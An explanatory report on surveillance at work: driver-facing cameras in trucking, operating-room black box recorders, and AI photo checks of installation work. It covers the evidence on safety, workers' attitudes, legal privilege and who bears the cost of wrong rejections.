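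NIOSH paid for the study, but the camera supplier coded the clips. The supplier refused to score collisions because of liability concerns, so Bell and colleagues left them out. In a later summary, NIOSH still listed as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash.

Of the clips with a clear view, 55% showed no risky driving, so precision would have been 45% if every clip had counted as a flag. The study's triggers were deliberately more sensitive than commercial ones, so a normal system of that era should have been more precise. The most common fault was an unfastened seat belt, which made up 41% of the behaviors that reviewers noted. Cameras can detect this, but motion sensors can't. A separate seat-belt sensor is not a full substitute for a camera, because ambulance drivers in an earlier study may have fooled one by fastening the belt behind their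 backs.

Other studies report large improvements, but their designs are weaker. The federal trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), funded a 17-week test of Lytx's DriveCam system on 100 trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that risky events fell by 52% in one fleet and 37% in the other. The test had no control group, so a change in weather or routes could have contributed.

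Much of the benefit may be possible without cameras. Virginia Tech researchers studied oil-field workers whose pickups carried hidden tracking devices without cameras, which let them first measure how the workers drove when they thought nobody was checking. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) reports that speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50% once the workers learned of the devices and received coaching.

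Camera makers have paid for some of the most optimistic figures. A 2014 study commissioned by Lytx projected that cameras in every commercial vehicle over 10,000 pounds would save about 800 lives a year (Lockridge, 2014, *Study Says Video-Based Safety System Could Cut Fatalities 20%*). The AAA Foundation, a road-safety charity, later projected that cameras in large trucks would save 293 lives a year. The two figures cover somewhat different vehicles, and both are projections rather than counts of crashes prevented.

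The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's nonprofit research body, is asking carriers for crash and safety data from before and after they installed cameras. ATRI (2026) hopes to find out which ways of managing the data improve safety. The results will need a comparison with carriers that did not install cameras.

Research on alerts helps explain why NIOSH's warning lights did so little. In a study of 228,000 vehicle visits summarized by TREDS, California truck drivers who received an in-cab warning before a highway work zone slowed down significantly more than a control group. Those warnings gave drivers information they might not have had, whereas a light that flashes after hard braking signals what the driver has just done.

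Alerts that are often wrong or unhelpful lose their effect. In *Building AI and Human Capital for Road Safety* (2023), bus drivers in India said their collision alarm went off whenever they pulled up close to the vehicle ahead at a red light, which they did to stop other drivers from cutting in. They also ignored some alarms because slowing down would have made them late. That system monitored the road, but a driver-facing camera that mistakes a glance at a mirror for distraction would create the same problem. Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026) heard about similar problems from the trucking managers they interviewed for *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, and concluded that the results depend mainly on how managers use the technology.

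### What drivers think

Drivers rate driver-facing cameras poorly. ATRI surveyed 2,100 drivers, and the 650 who had one gave it an average of 2.24 out of 10, according to Fuels Market News. Drivers who had never had one gave ratings less than half as high, an ATRI researcher said in CCJ's *How drivers, legal experts and insurers feel about driver-facing cameras*. Experience with the cameras may make drivers dislike them less, or the drivers who object most may avoid carriers that use them.

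Privacy was the main complaint, because long-haul drivers eat, sleep and change clothes in the cab. Wendt (2023), in *Research*, describes reports of cameras that switched on at random and of managers who discussed footage from off-duty hours. Some women said that the employees reviewing their footage had commented on their appearance or sexually harassed them. Women rated the protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did. Drivers rated event-based cameras only slightly higher for privacy than always-on cameras, at 1.86 out of 10 against 1.58.

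Approval was 87% higher where carriers used the footage for coaching, training and designing safety programs, but a score of 1.7 raised by 87% is still only about 3.2. These carriers may also treat their drivers better in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

A newer survey of 267 field-service workers, such as plumbers and electricians, is more favorable to monitoring. In June 2026, 82% said that bonuses tied to safety scores would motivate them to drive better, Work Truck reports. Linxup, which sells fleet tracking, commissioned the survey. Workers who want a bonus also may not approve of the camera.

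### A crash at a green light

One driver in ATRI's survey described the claim truckers fear, in which a car runs a red light and hits a truck. The road-facing camera shows that the truck had a green light, but the driver-facing camera shows the trucker taking a drink at the moment of the crash.

A carrier that has both clips can send the first to the car driver's insurer straight away, which may end the claim. It doesn't have to volunteer the second, but if the car driver sues, their lawyer can demand both during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The lawyer can also ask for older clips and coaching records. If supervisors had already told the truck driver three times not to drink at the wheel, the lawyer will argue that the carrier knew about the danger and left the driver on the road.

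In California, an injured person can recover part of their losses even if they are mostly to blame. If a jury put 10% of the blame on the trucker for the drink, a $1 million loss would cost the carrier $100,000. With only the road-facing clip, the carrier might have paid nothing.

This explains why lawyers prefer cameras that face the road. ATRI asked defense attorneys, in-house lawyers and claims experts how often footage decides a case. Heavy Duty Trucking reports their estimates, along with those of insurers:

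| Footage and who made the estimate | Clears the driver | Shows negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Road-facing, legal experts | 63% | 36% |
| Driver-facing, legal experts | 49% | 39% |
| Driver-facing, insurers | 52% | 38% |

These are estimates by people who mostly defend carriers, not counts of actual cases. They suggest that driver-facing footage clears the driver only slightly more often than it shows them at fault, and footage from the road-facing camera would have cleared some of those drivers anyway.

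Carriers also take a legal risk whether they choose event-based or always-on cameras. Of the legal experts, 88% preferred event-based cameras, because an always-on camera gives the other side's lawyer weeks of footage to search for minor faults. Yet 77% knew of at least one event-based camera that had missed critical behavior. They advised carriers to keep footage of an incident until the deadline for a lawsuit has passed, usually two years, and to delete incident-free footage regularly. Regular deletion protects the driver's privacy as well as the carrier, but it also removes footage that might show years of careful driving.

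The carrier in the example decides whether to release the clip before a lawsuit, and the driver can see it only if company policy allows it or if the driver becomes a party to the case. Only 47% of drivers in the survey thought drivers should have full access, while 40% of the legal experts and 39% of the insurers favored access for drivers. A European driver could demand a copy under data protection law.

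The carrier can also use the clip in proceedings in which the driver takes no part. Heavy Duty Trucking's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* explains that the FMCSA accepts video as proof that a crash was not preventable, which improves the carrier's safety score. The driver may still lose a bonus or the job if the same video shows them drinking coffee.

### What insurers offer and require

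In ATRI's survey, 35% of insurers required a road-facing camera and none required a driver-facing one. A quarter helped with the cost of equipment and installation through discounts of 5% to 15%, and 21% cut premiums by 1% to 10% for carriers with driver-facing cameras. If a carrier paid $15,000 a year to insure a truck, the premium cut would save it $150 to $1,500 a year, and the lower amount might not cover the cost of the camera.

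Insurers had good reason to want the cameras. Most said that policyholders who installed them had improved their safety by 10% to 45%, though part of that may be because careful carriers buy cameras first. Insurers offered few discounts, which suggests that they either doubted the improvement or kept most of the savings. A carrier with fewer claims should eventually pay lower premiums, but that depends on competition between insurers.

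Only 36% of the insurers thought they should have direct access to the footage. They can get much of the benefit without it, because carriers have good reason to send clips that help defend a claim. By September 2026, however, carriers were volunteering camera data to insurers. *How Camera Data Can Strengthen a Fleet's Insurance Renewal* (Brown, 2026) draws on an insurer and a broker to explain how a fleet can use video data and coaching records to argue for better terms. If the safest carriers all do this, insurers may start to suspect that carriers offering no data are less safe. Cameras could then become nearly compulsory even if no policy requires them.

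Lawsuits put similar pressure on carriers. ATRI's *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras* (Leslie, 2024) advises carriers that don't want driver-facing cameras to document other safety procedures that make the cameras redundant and to avoid buying systems with an inactive driver-facing camera. A plaintiff's lawyer could ask a jury why the company had a camera and left it off.

### Face scans, sound and union contracts

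Some states limit the cameras more than others. Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, warns carriers about laws on wiretapping, biometric data and notice to employees. Wiretap laws matter when a camera records sound, because some states require everyone in a conversation to consent. The legal experts in ATRI's survey recommended removing audio altogether.

Illinois gives drivers the strongest basis for a lawsuit. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. Drivers can sue for $1,000 if the violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of one person count as one violation. A company that scanned 1,000 drivers without a release could still owe $1 million to $5 million.

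Truck drivers have sued camera makers under Illinois's biometric privacy law. In *Karling v. Samsara*, a federal judge in Illinois refused in 2022 to dismiss a driver's suit against Samsara, one of the largest camera makers. Such cases depend on how the software processes the driver's face. The law excludes photographs, so it probably doesn't cover a camera that only stores video. Teletrac Navman's cameras, which can identify the driver biometrically, are much closer to what the law describes. Software that tracks the eyes to detect drowsiness, without identifying the driver, is harder to classify.

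A successful suit may not get the camera removed, because the Illinois law lets an employer make signing the release a condition of employment. A carrier that completes the required paperwork can therefore require the scan. Drivers get notice and can sue for damages, but they can't refuse the scan without risking their jobs.

A union contract can go further. The Teamsters negotiated limits on driver-facing cameras in their 2023 national contract with the delivery company UPS. Most American truck drivers have no union to negotiate for them, but they can still choose where to work. A witness for truckers told the Senate Commerce Committee that supporters of a program for teenage drivers had blamed its failure on a requirement for inward-facing cameras. The witness thought it failed because the job had become unattractive. Either explanation gives carriers that need drivers a reason to be cautious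 about cameras.

### Monitoring and bargaining power

Two economics studies measured how monitoring changes the relationship between drivers and the people they work for. The devices in both studies recorded the vehicle's movements and involved no AI or driver-facing cameras, so the studies can show how better information affects a contract but not what it is like for drivers to have a camera pointed at them.

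In American trucking, some drivers own their trucks and others drive a company's. Baker and Hubbard (2000), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, found that as on-board computers spread, fewer drivers owned their trucks, especially on long hauls. Drivers of company trucks also drove better with a computer than without one.

A hypothetical example shows why truck ownership would shift from drivers to carriers. Suppose a company driver who speeds and brakes hard costs the carrier $3,000 a year in fuel and repairs. A driver who owns the truck pays those costs and so drives carefully, but can also demand more money at short notice, because the carrier can't move the load without the truck. If this haggling costs the carrier $2,000 a year, it is better off using owner-drivers. Now suppose a computer reports how company drivers handle their trucks, and the cost of careless driving falls to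 $500. The carrier then saves $1,500 a year by owning the truck instead of using an owner-driver. The change is largest for long hauls, where the carrier could previously see the least of the driving.

Drivers lost some bargaining power as a result, since a driver who owns a truck can take it to another carrier. But they also no longer had truck debt or repair bills, so the change in ownership doesn't necessarily mean their earnings fell. Carriers also did not install the computers at random, and a company might have bought them because it planned to expand its own fleet.

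Which companies a monitoring device favors also depends on what it measures. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* found that features improving drivers' incentives led more shippers to haul goods in their own trucks, while features that helped dispatchers match trucks to loads favored independent trucking companies, which have more loads to match. Driver-facing cameras mainly affect incentives, since they check drivers' conduct and don't help find the next load. If the same logic holds, they should favor companies that employ their drivers directly.

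The second study was a randomized trial on commuter minibuses in Nairobi, Kenya. In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted 255 minibuses with devices that reported location, productivity and safety, and randomly chose which owners could see the data on a phone app.

Drivers there pay the owner an agreed sum each day and keep whatever they earn above it. Owners could not see how many fares a driver collected or how the driver treated the vehicle. In *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schoenholzer 2020), owners who received the data lowered the daily sum and in return expected more work and less risk. Drivers worked longer hours and did less of the risky driving that leads to repairs. The owners' costs fell and their profits rose.

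In an invented example, a driver collects 5,000 shillings a day and pays the owner 3,000. If the owner lowers the payment to 2,800 and the driver works longer to collect 5,400, the driver takes home 2,600 instead of 2,000. The owner receives 200 less but gains 300 overall if repairs cost 500 less. The researchers' economic model suggests that total welfare rose because owners' costs fell, but that doesn't establish that each driver was better off, since drivers may also work more hours. The safety gain concerns damage the owner pays for, and passengers face other risks.

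In both countries, the party that received the data changed its arrangement with drivers. American carriers could use the data to replace the incentive that ownership gave drivers, so they took over the trucks. Kenyan owners still needed drivers to choose to work harder and drive gently, so they lowered the daily payment that drivers owed them. Many American carriers pay drivers by the mile and have no such payment to lower, so they would have to share the gains from a camera through bonuses or higher pay. About 7% of the drivers in ATRI's survey suggested a raise to make the cameras acceptable.

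## Operating-room recorders and confidential footage

Hospitals that record operations tend to promise staff that faces will be blurred, footage will be deleted within about a month, and results will be reported for teams instead of individuals. A trucking company, by contrast, can use cab footage to coach a named driver or settle a claim. The best-known operating-room recorder is the OR Black Box, made by the Toronto company Surgical Safety Technologies. Recordings from one Danish operating room showed teams completing about half of their safety checklist, while the medical records listed nearly all of it as done. There is little good evidence so far that such findings have made surgery safer. The safeguards that reassure staff can also deprive an injured patient of the best evidence of what happened.

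### From the operating room to the score

Teodor Grantcharov, now a professor of surgery at Stanford, invented the recorder. As a trainee in Copenhagen in the 1990s, he noticed how much his colleagues' skills and results varied, according to Stanford Medicine (2022). He moved to Toronto in 2006, and within a few years he and a group of engineers installed a prototype in a hospital there.

Cameras and microphones record the room, and the system combines the recordings with the patient's vital signs and data from the surgical equipment, so a reviewer can see what the team was doing when an alarm sounded. *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)* (Nippak, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ontario hospital that sends its recordings to the manufacturer's data center for analysis. The manufacturer therefore holds the footage, as Axon does for many police departments.

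Both people and software analyze the recordings, according to the Ottawa Hospital's case study, *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*. One common task is to check whether the surgical team completed the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization introduced in 2008, and to flag any step that nobody carried out. The team is supposed to stop and go through the checklist aloud before anesthesia (the sign-in), before the first cut (the time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (the sign-out).

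### What the safeguards protect

Patient Safety Solutions reports that the system at Northwell, a New York hospital group, removes identifying details and blurs the team's faces. This protects staff from strangers better than from colleagues, who may recognize them by their build, their speech or the operation itself. Software can distort voices, but reviewers still have to understand the words to check whether the team went through the checklist, and they may also need to know who was speaking. In Copenhagen, researchers from the hospital where the operations took place noted the surgeon's rank and which profession led each part of the checklist.

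Recordings are normally deleted within 30 days, according to AJN Off the Charts, a nursing journal's blog. The Copenhagen researchers collected operations over about two months and watched them at the company's offices in Toronto, so they probably kept some for longer. Scores are also kept longer than the video, and researchers at one Texas hospital later analyzed two years of them.

The rule that results describe teams, not individuals, is the least secure. Surgical Safety Technologies promises a "non-punitive environment" in which practitioners assess their team's performance, but also says the recorder helps identify and address "toxic behavior or bullying", which a hospital can't do without identifying the person responsible. The first-year study of the recorder compared trainees' technical skills with those of "the attending surgeon", apparently a single person whom colleagues could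 easily identify.

Anonymity also limits research. To find out whether a skipped check harmed anyone, researchers have to connect the recording to a particular patient's results. In *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues (2025) suggest an "honest broker", an intermediary who links the two sets of data and passes them on without names.

In Copenhagen, people had anonymity and could also refuse to be recorded. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* that the recorder ran only if the patient and all staff had given written consent. Few of the truck drivers, police officers or factory workers in the earlier cases could switch off a camera by objecting.

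### Errors, distractions and skipped checks

Jung, Jüni and colleagues (2020), in *First-year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study*, followed 132 consecutive patients who had elective keyhole surgery at one hospital. Expert analysts found a median of 20 errors, 8 events and 138 auditory distractions per operation. These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because an error can be as minor as gripping tissue too hard, and an auditory distraction can be an alarm or a door opening. The study did not compare recorded operations with unrecorded ones, so it cannot show whether the recorder reduced errors.

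Siegel and colleagues reviewed 17 studies published from 2018 to 2024, all of which used the OR Black Box. Combined results from five studies showed about one distraction a minute, within the range that observers in the room had already reported. Combined results from three showed about one error every seven minutes, but the 95% range ran from an impossible rate below zero to one every three minutes. The studies differed greatly in what they counted.

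Grantcharov co-wrote 13 of the 17, as well as the Copenhagen study and the Texas studies described below. As a founder, he has reason to publish studies in which his product finds problems, though this does not make the counts wrong.

The Copenhagen study compared video of 45 gynecological operations from 2021 with the electronic medical records of the same operations. Three researchers watched the videos and checked 28 checklist items against the boxes that nurses had ticked in the records. Teams completed 47% of the items on video, but nurses had ticked 89% as complete.

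| Checklist step | On video | In the medical record |
|---|---|---|
| Team held a sign-out | 80% | 93% |
| Team members introduced themselves | 7% | 96% |
| Team discussed the need for preventive antibiotics | 11% | 69% |
| Team discussed the risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% |
| Team counted needles, instruments and sponges at sign-out* | 42% | 100% |

*Share of the operations with a sign-out, which were 36 on video and 42 in the record.

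Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which credited an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Teams counted the sponges in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound, which was too early to get credit. They also checked the anesthesia machine without announcing it. Strict scoring does not explain the first row, however. In at least six operations, the record listed a sign-out that the video did not show.

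Results from larger American samples were better. In *The OR Black Box* (2022), Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues scored 3,879 planned operations at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas and found that teams covered 67% of the checklist's content. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues examined more than 7,000 operations at seven North American hospitals and, like the Danish researchers, found that the final pause was the weakest.

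### Did feedback change practice?

Duke University Hospital has used operating-room recordings to improve the tracking of tissue samples and to study how staff position patients, since poor positioning can injure skin and nerves, according to the American Hospital Association's *How OR 'Black Boxes' Are Helping to Improve Safety*. Heikkilä writes in *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us* that Duke also uses the data to check whether patients get antibiotics on time and to cut the time rooms stand empty. She describes such improvements as small and says no large peer-reviewed study had yet shown that the recorders reduce complications or save lives.

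Most of the studies covered in the later review by Siegel and colleagues only describe what happened in the room, so the review does not fill that gap. In one study, researchers timed each stage of a hysterectomy so that teams could compare themselves with a benchmark, but nobody tested whether the teams then worked faster.

The closest thing to evidence on patients' health comes from UT Southwestern. Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of team performance on the surgical safety checklist on patient outcomes*, used AI to score how well teams performed the checklist in operations on 4,581 patients, then compared the scores with medical records. A better score was associated with 4% lower odds of death (95% range 2% to 6%). If that is the reduction for each point on a 100-point scale, a score ten points higher would correspond to odds about a third lower.

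That would be a large benefit, but the study looked back at ordinary operations and did not assign any teams to do the checklist better. Teams probably go through it more carefully when the patient is stable and nobody is in a hurry, and those patients are less likely to die anyway. The result supports doing the checklist well, but it cannot show that recording or feedback made teams do so.

A French survey paper credits Jung's study with significant reductions in technical errors after a year of recording, but the study's abstract reports no such comparison. The Copenhagen figures don't suggest that recording alone is enough either. Teams were still leaving out half of the list when the study began, although the recorder had been in use for nearly 12 months. Because the results are anonymous and carry no penalty, recording has little of the deterrent effect it might have on a police officer,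 so any improvement would have to come from what the team learns.

### Unplugged cameras

Apex Anesthesia's *The OR Black Box®* describes how staff reacted to the first American installation, in New York. Its writers had also thought of Big Brother at first. Someone unplugged the cameras. Some staff did not want to work in the room, which made it hard to staff every day. Staff also stopped talking during operations for fear of the microphones. This was potentially the most harmful reaction, because a surgical team depends on people speaking up when something looks wrong.

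Slosse, Allemang-Trivalle and colleagues surveyed 699 French surgeons, anesthesiologists and nurses for *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (2026). About four in five thought recording was useful for training, but more than half said they would feel mistrustful working in a recorded room, and about three-quarters feared that someone would use the data against them. Few had worked with a recorder, and most people who opened the questionnaire did not finish it.

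In Ontario, Nippak and colleagues surveyed all 50 nurses on one unit and concluded that attitudes were positive, but the responses were more mixed. While 58% agreed that the recorder could improve safety culture, 40% agreed that it would improve communication and 42% disagreed. Nine nurses added comments, and some of them feared punishment, lawsuits or being barred from the operating room if they refused.

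Hospitals have won acceptance for recorders mostly by giving staff some control. In Brazil, doctors objected to microphones but accepted cameras, which they already knew from security systems, according to Advisory Board (2024). But the Copenhagen researchers counted a checklist item only when someone said it aloud, so a recorder without sound would miss most of the checklist. *Surgical Black Box*, from the malpractice insurer MedPro, advises hospitals to ask surgical teams for input on how the recorder will fit into their work, and to involve patients. Northwell told staff that reviewers would look for faults in the system, not in individuals.

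Patients are much more supportive of recording. In the French survey, 84.8% of 132 patients supported it, though patient associations had recruited them and over a third had suffered complications. *The OR black box in urology* (Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.2% of 316 urology patients in Germany agreed to let the hospital store video of their operation. Their surgeon had given them the questionnaire before the operation, when it is hard to refuse.

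### The injured patient

Suppose a surgeon burns a patient's bowel without noticing. The patient goes home, falls seriously ill and sees a lawyer two months later. If the hospital deletes recordings after 30 days, the video is gone by then. American courts can penalize a party for destroying evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit, but this hospital may not have known that anything was wrong, so the deletion could go unpenalized and still decide the dispute.

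If the patient had come back within a week, the hospital might have kept the video, and the lawyer would ask for it. The hospital would probably claim a quality-review privilege, a legal rule that keeps material from internal safety reviews out of court. US states protect, to varying degrees, the work of hospital committees that review doctors' care. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects material that a hospital prepares for an outside patient safety organization, but not the patient's medical record or other original records.

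Protection therefore depends largely on whether a video is part of the review or an original record of the operation. A hospital has a stronger claim to protection if it records only for quality review and stores the video apart from the patient's chart. The patient's lawyer can still argue that the camera captured facts, as a witness would, and that a later committee meeting doesn't make those facts secret.

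The argument for secrecy is that without it, staff may speak less openly and hospitals may refuse to record. Some staff in New York stopped talking when they thought others might hear the recording. Hospital lawyers often oppose video even if the hospital would destroy it straight after review, and Patient Safety Solutions thinks it might take a clear law in every state to persuade more hospitals to record. If the choice is between protected footage and none, the injured patient loses nothing through secrecy, and later patients may be safer.

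But the patient was unconscious, and may want to sue the people who wrote the medical record. The Copenhagen comparison shows how much such a record can differ from the video, even when nobody has a lawsuit in mind. In the French survey, 70.2% of patients with past complications wanted to be able to use recordings as legal evidence, against 47.1% of the others. In the German survey, 82.8% of patients wanted access to documentation of complications.

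The federal privilege also favors providers over patients. Protected material can be disclosed if every provider it identifies agrees, so a surgical team could release a video that clears it but withhold one that doesn't, even if the patient demands it. Trucking companies have a similar advantage with crash clips, but only until a lawsuit begins.

A fairer rule would protect the reviewers' scores and discussions but require hospitals to keep the raw video of any operation followed by a serious complication and make it available to the patient. Staff would lose some of their reassurance, but only for the small share of operations that go badly. The harder problem is that complications often appear after 30 days, so hospitals would have to store all footage for longer.

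Under the British rules described in *The Next Upgrade for Surgical Procedure-Based Assessments*, doctors who record for teaching or assessment need consent and must stop if the patient asks. The rules let them leave the camera off, but they must store everything they do record and may not permanently edit parts out. In the European Union, patients can request a copy of footage that identifies them. Fully anonymizing the video would take it outside data protection law, so protecting patients' privacy this way could also remove their right to see it.

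Florida has come closest to settling the privilege question in the patient's favor. Its voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to hospital records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the federal act did not override that right. The case concerned written incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep, so a court could rule differently on a video that no law requires.

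## AI checks of installation and building work for manufacturers and insurers

Some manufacturers and main contractors now judge installation work from photos and device data, without sending an inspector. ChargePoint, a US maker of electric vehicle chargers, asks for photos of a new charger before it provides warranty service. Service Stream, an Australian engineering contractor, uses AI to check photos of completed jobs before it pays the subcontractors who did them. These photos are meant for deciding who gets paid or covered, unlike operating-room footage, which hospitals try to keep out of decisions about individuals. ChargePoint's terms make customers bear the cost of a failed check, with no exception for mistaken failures.

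### Photos before warranty service

Under ChargePoint's *Remote Site Validation Process*, the company no longer sends anyone to validate newly installed AC chargers, the slower kind common in car parks. The owner or installer photographs the breaker box, the whole charger, its internal wiring and any gateway that connects it to the network. ChargePoint compares the photos with data the charger transmits. If nobody can supply a photo of the internal wiring, external photos are enough, provided the charger has already completed charging sessions without alarms.

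ChargePoint's documents don't mention AI, so its staff may be reviewing every photo themselves. The terms would work the same way if software reviewed the photos.

If a customer's own installer fails the check, ChargePoint's *Installation, Commissioning, and Activation* (2025) lets the company withhold the charger's warranty and cloud service until someone fixes the problem to its "reasonable satisfaction". The customer pays to correct faulty site preparation and may owe extra fees for a new appointment.

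A long dispute can also use up warranty time. Under ChargePoint's (2025) terms, the standard two-year warranty begins when the charger is activated or six months after it ships, whichever comes first, and a customer can claim only for an activated charger. If an argument over wiring delays activation until nine months after shipping, the customer loses three months of cover.

The customer can argue over the word "reasonable." In the United States, warranty disputes go to private arbitration, where the winner is entitled to reasonable legal fees from the loser. Arbitration might be worthwhile for a site with 50 chargers, but hardly for one disputed photo. The installer can't use it because they are not a party to the warranty.

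### AI approval before payment

At Service Stream, field workers photograph the site before and after the work. A complex job can produce hundreds of images, and the company has to review more than a million a month. iTnews' *Service Stream is checking field work with computer vision* reports that Simon Fisher, the company's head of data and AI, said in a talk that slow approvals delayed both the company's income and its payments to subcontractors.

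The first version gave a model all the images at once, along with the job's written requirements. The model approved work without evidence and chose images that made no sense as proof. Service Stream then removed duplicates and combined the remaining images into a single tiled picture.

The larger change was to the rules. Service Stream's analysts had drifted from the written requirements, often skipping a criterion when other photos clearly showed the work was done. The company interviewed them and rewrote the model's instructions to match their practice. This probably spares subcontractors some pointless rejections, but the model now applies rules that differ from the formal documents. A subcontractor who followed those documents could not tell from them why a job had failed.

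Fisher put the accuracy at 94% to 95% and said the system halved review time. These are the company's own figures, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate wrong approvals from wrong rejections. If that accuracy rate applied to whole jobs, a subcontractor with 400 jobs a year would receive 20 to 24 wrong decisions.

A failed check presumably delays payment until the subcontractor sends better evidence or redoes the work. The company still employs analysts who could overrule the model, but Fisher described no way for a subcontractor to ask them to. Service Stream has some reason to be lenient because it wants its own client to pay, but ChargePoint lacks that incentive, since every warranty it activates could cost it money.

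### What an inspector can check

ChargePoint's *Express 250 Installation Validation Form*, for one of its fast DC chargers, requires checks that photos don't fully capture. The person on site must confirm that the anchor bolts are tightened to 70 foot-pounds, that the wires hold when pulled and pushed, and that the input voltage is within 10% of 480 volts. Some connections also get a paint mark after tightening, but a photo of the mark doesn't show whether anyone used a torque wrench first. Whoever signs the form agrees to pay additional fees if any information is wrong or missing.

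ChargePoint still requires an authorized partner to visit its DC chargers before they go into service. Its written terms from December 2025 are less strict for this visit than for the document review. The service is complete once inspections find no *critical* defects, whereas the company can withhold activation over any deficiency in a customer-hired installer's work (ChargePoint, 2025). An inspector can also ask why a job looks unusual and accept the answer.

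Inspection visits reach far fewer jobs than AI checks can. IQGeo, which sells the AI, claims in *Customer Installation* (2026) that only 10% of fiber installations get checked after the technician leaves, and that AI can check all of them. According to an interview in Fibre Systems, the Swiss operator Swisscom tripled its inspection capacity without enlarging its quality team. GSMA makes a similar claim in *How Türk Telekom Achieved a 98% Reduction in Site Inspection Time* (2026). These figures cover speed and volume but not how many faults the software missed or how much sound work it rejected.

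Photo checks and visits can also complement each other. Australia's Clean Energy Regulator found through inspections that many solar batteries had poor safety labels. Since March 1, 2026, installers have had to photograph the labels on every battery, with the place and time embedded in the image, according to its *Solar battery photo guide*. Inspectors had completed 1,000 visits when the regulator announced the rule. The regulator uses AI to help check the photos, and if the photos are missing, it delays or rejects the claim for the certificates that subsidize the battery. Labels suit this kind of check because a photo shows nearly everything that matters about them.

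In Florida, the City of Tampa's *Offline Field Report Checklist* (2026) tells contractors who replace an air conditioner to upload photos through an app, which automatically schedules an inspection for the next business day.

### Who pays for a wrong rejection

Suppose an installer does 400 jobs a year, all of them sound, and the manufacturer's model wrongly rejects 3% of them, or 12 jobs. If each rejection costs $150 in repeat visits, the installer loses $1,800 a year, or $4.50 a job. Across 1,000 such installers, the mistakes would cost $1.8 million a year, and the manufacturer, which chose the model, would pay none of it.

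When the AI wrongly fails sound work, the manufacturer would have trouble finding the mistake in its records. The installer's easiest response is usually to go back, take a clearer photo and submit it again. The manufacturer then sees a failed check followed by a passed one, just as it would if the installer had fixed a real fault.

The manufacturer therefore has a reason to set the model too strictly. For example, a lenient setting might reject only 1% of sound work but miss faults that cost the manufacturer $1,000 a year per installer in warranty repairs. A strict setting might reject 3% of sound work but halve those repairs.

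| Yearly cost per installer | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections, paid by the installer | $600 | $1,800 |
| Missed faults, paid by the manufacturer | $1,000 | $500 |
| Total | $1,600 | $2,300 |

The strict setting saves the manufacturer $500 and costs the installer $1,200. If the manufacturer had to refund $150 for every wrong rejection, it would bear the full cost of either setting and choose the lenient one. ChargePoint's installation terms include no such refund, and its warranty excludes liability for lost business. For faults that could start a fire, a strict setting may well be worth $2,300, but that doesn't justify making the installer pay most of it.

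A rejection is more likely to be wrong when the installer is careful. If 1% of an installer's jobs are faulty and the model catches nearly all of those, about three in four of its rejections will be wrong. For an installer with faults in 20% of jobs, about one in nine would be wrong. Even if most rejections are justified overall, a manufacturer may be wrong to assume the same for its best installers.

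The cost also depends heavily on timing. If the installer is still on site, a rejection takes a few minutes and another photo to resolve. Service Stream plans to run more of its checks on the worker's phone, so that the software can ask for a missing photo before the worker leaves. That would remove most of the $150, except when the model keeps rejecting good work however often the worker photographs it.

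### The case for a verified record

The opposing argument is that records protect careful installers, because much installation work is bad. According to ACHR News, the US Department of Energy estimates that more than 70% of home air conditioners and heat pumps are installed with at least one fault that proper testing could have prevented. When a unit fails, a manufacturer that knows this will suspect the installer, and a careful installer without records has little evidence to offer in defense.

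measureQuick's *Equipment Warranty Claims* describes how records could help. The installer measures the system when it goes in and again when it fails, and attaches photos of the broken part. If the first readings were normal, the installation is a less likely cause. measureQuick sells the software that takes the readings, and its page is advice to customers, not evidence that manufacturers accept such reports. The reasoning is sound all the same. If one false accusation costs the installer in the example $3,000 in free repairs and lost custom, the record pays for the $1,800 of wrong rejections as long as it prevents one accusation every 20 months.

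This works only if the installer has the record. For another of its fast chargers, ChargePoint tells installers to keep their own copies of the commissioning form and photos so that it can request them later, but the installers can use them too.

Records of safe work could also help a small firm with insurance by substituting for a missing claims history. American insurers multiply a contractor's workers' compensation premium by a rating based on its past claims, and a new or very small firm generally has no rating of its own. Some contractors similarly use vehicle-camera data from their fleets in premium negotiations, according to the insurance broker Gallagher. However, the best published evidence comes from large building sites.

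### An insurer that requires cameras

The insurer Zurich requires Arrowsight cameras on every construction project it insures in New York under a "wrap-up", a single policy that covers the contractors on a project (Zurich, 2025). Fixed cameras film the site, and each day Arrowsight's reviewers flag risky and exemplary behavior for coaching. People lead this review, so it is not an AI check, but it shows that an insurer can require cameras once it trusts the footage.

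Zurich found that claims were more than 50% less frequent at nine New York projects with the cameras than at 12 without them. Insurance Journal's *Zurich, Arrowsight Camera-Coaching Pilot Slashes NYC Workers’ Compensation Claims* (2025) calls this a drop, but Zurich did not compare the same sites before and after. A Zurich executive described the contractors with cameras as "willing to invest in safety", so they may have had fewer accidents anyway. Zurich published no claim counts, and it now sells the service.

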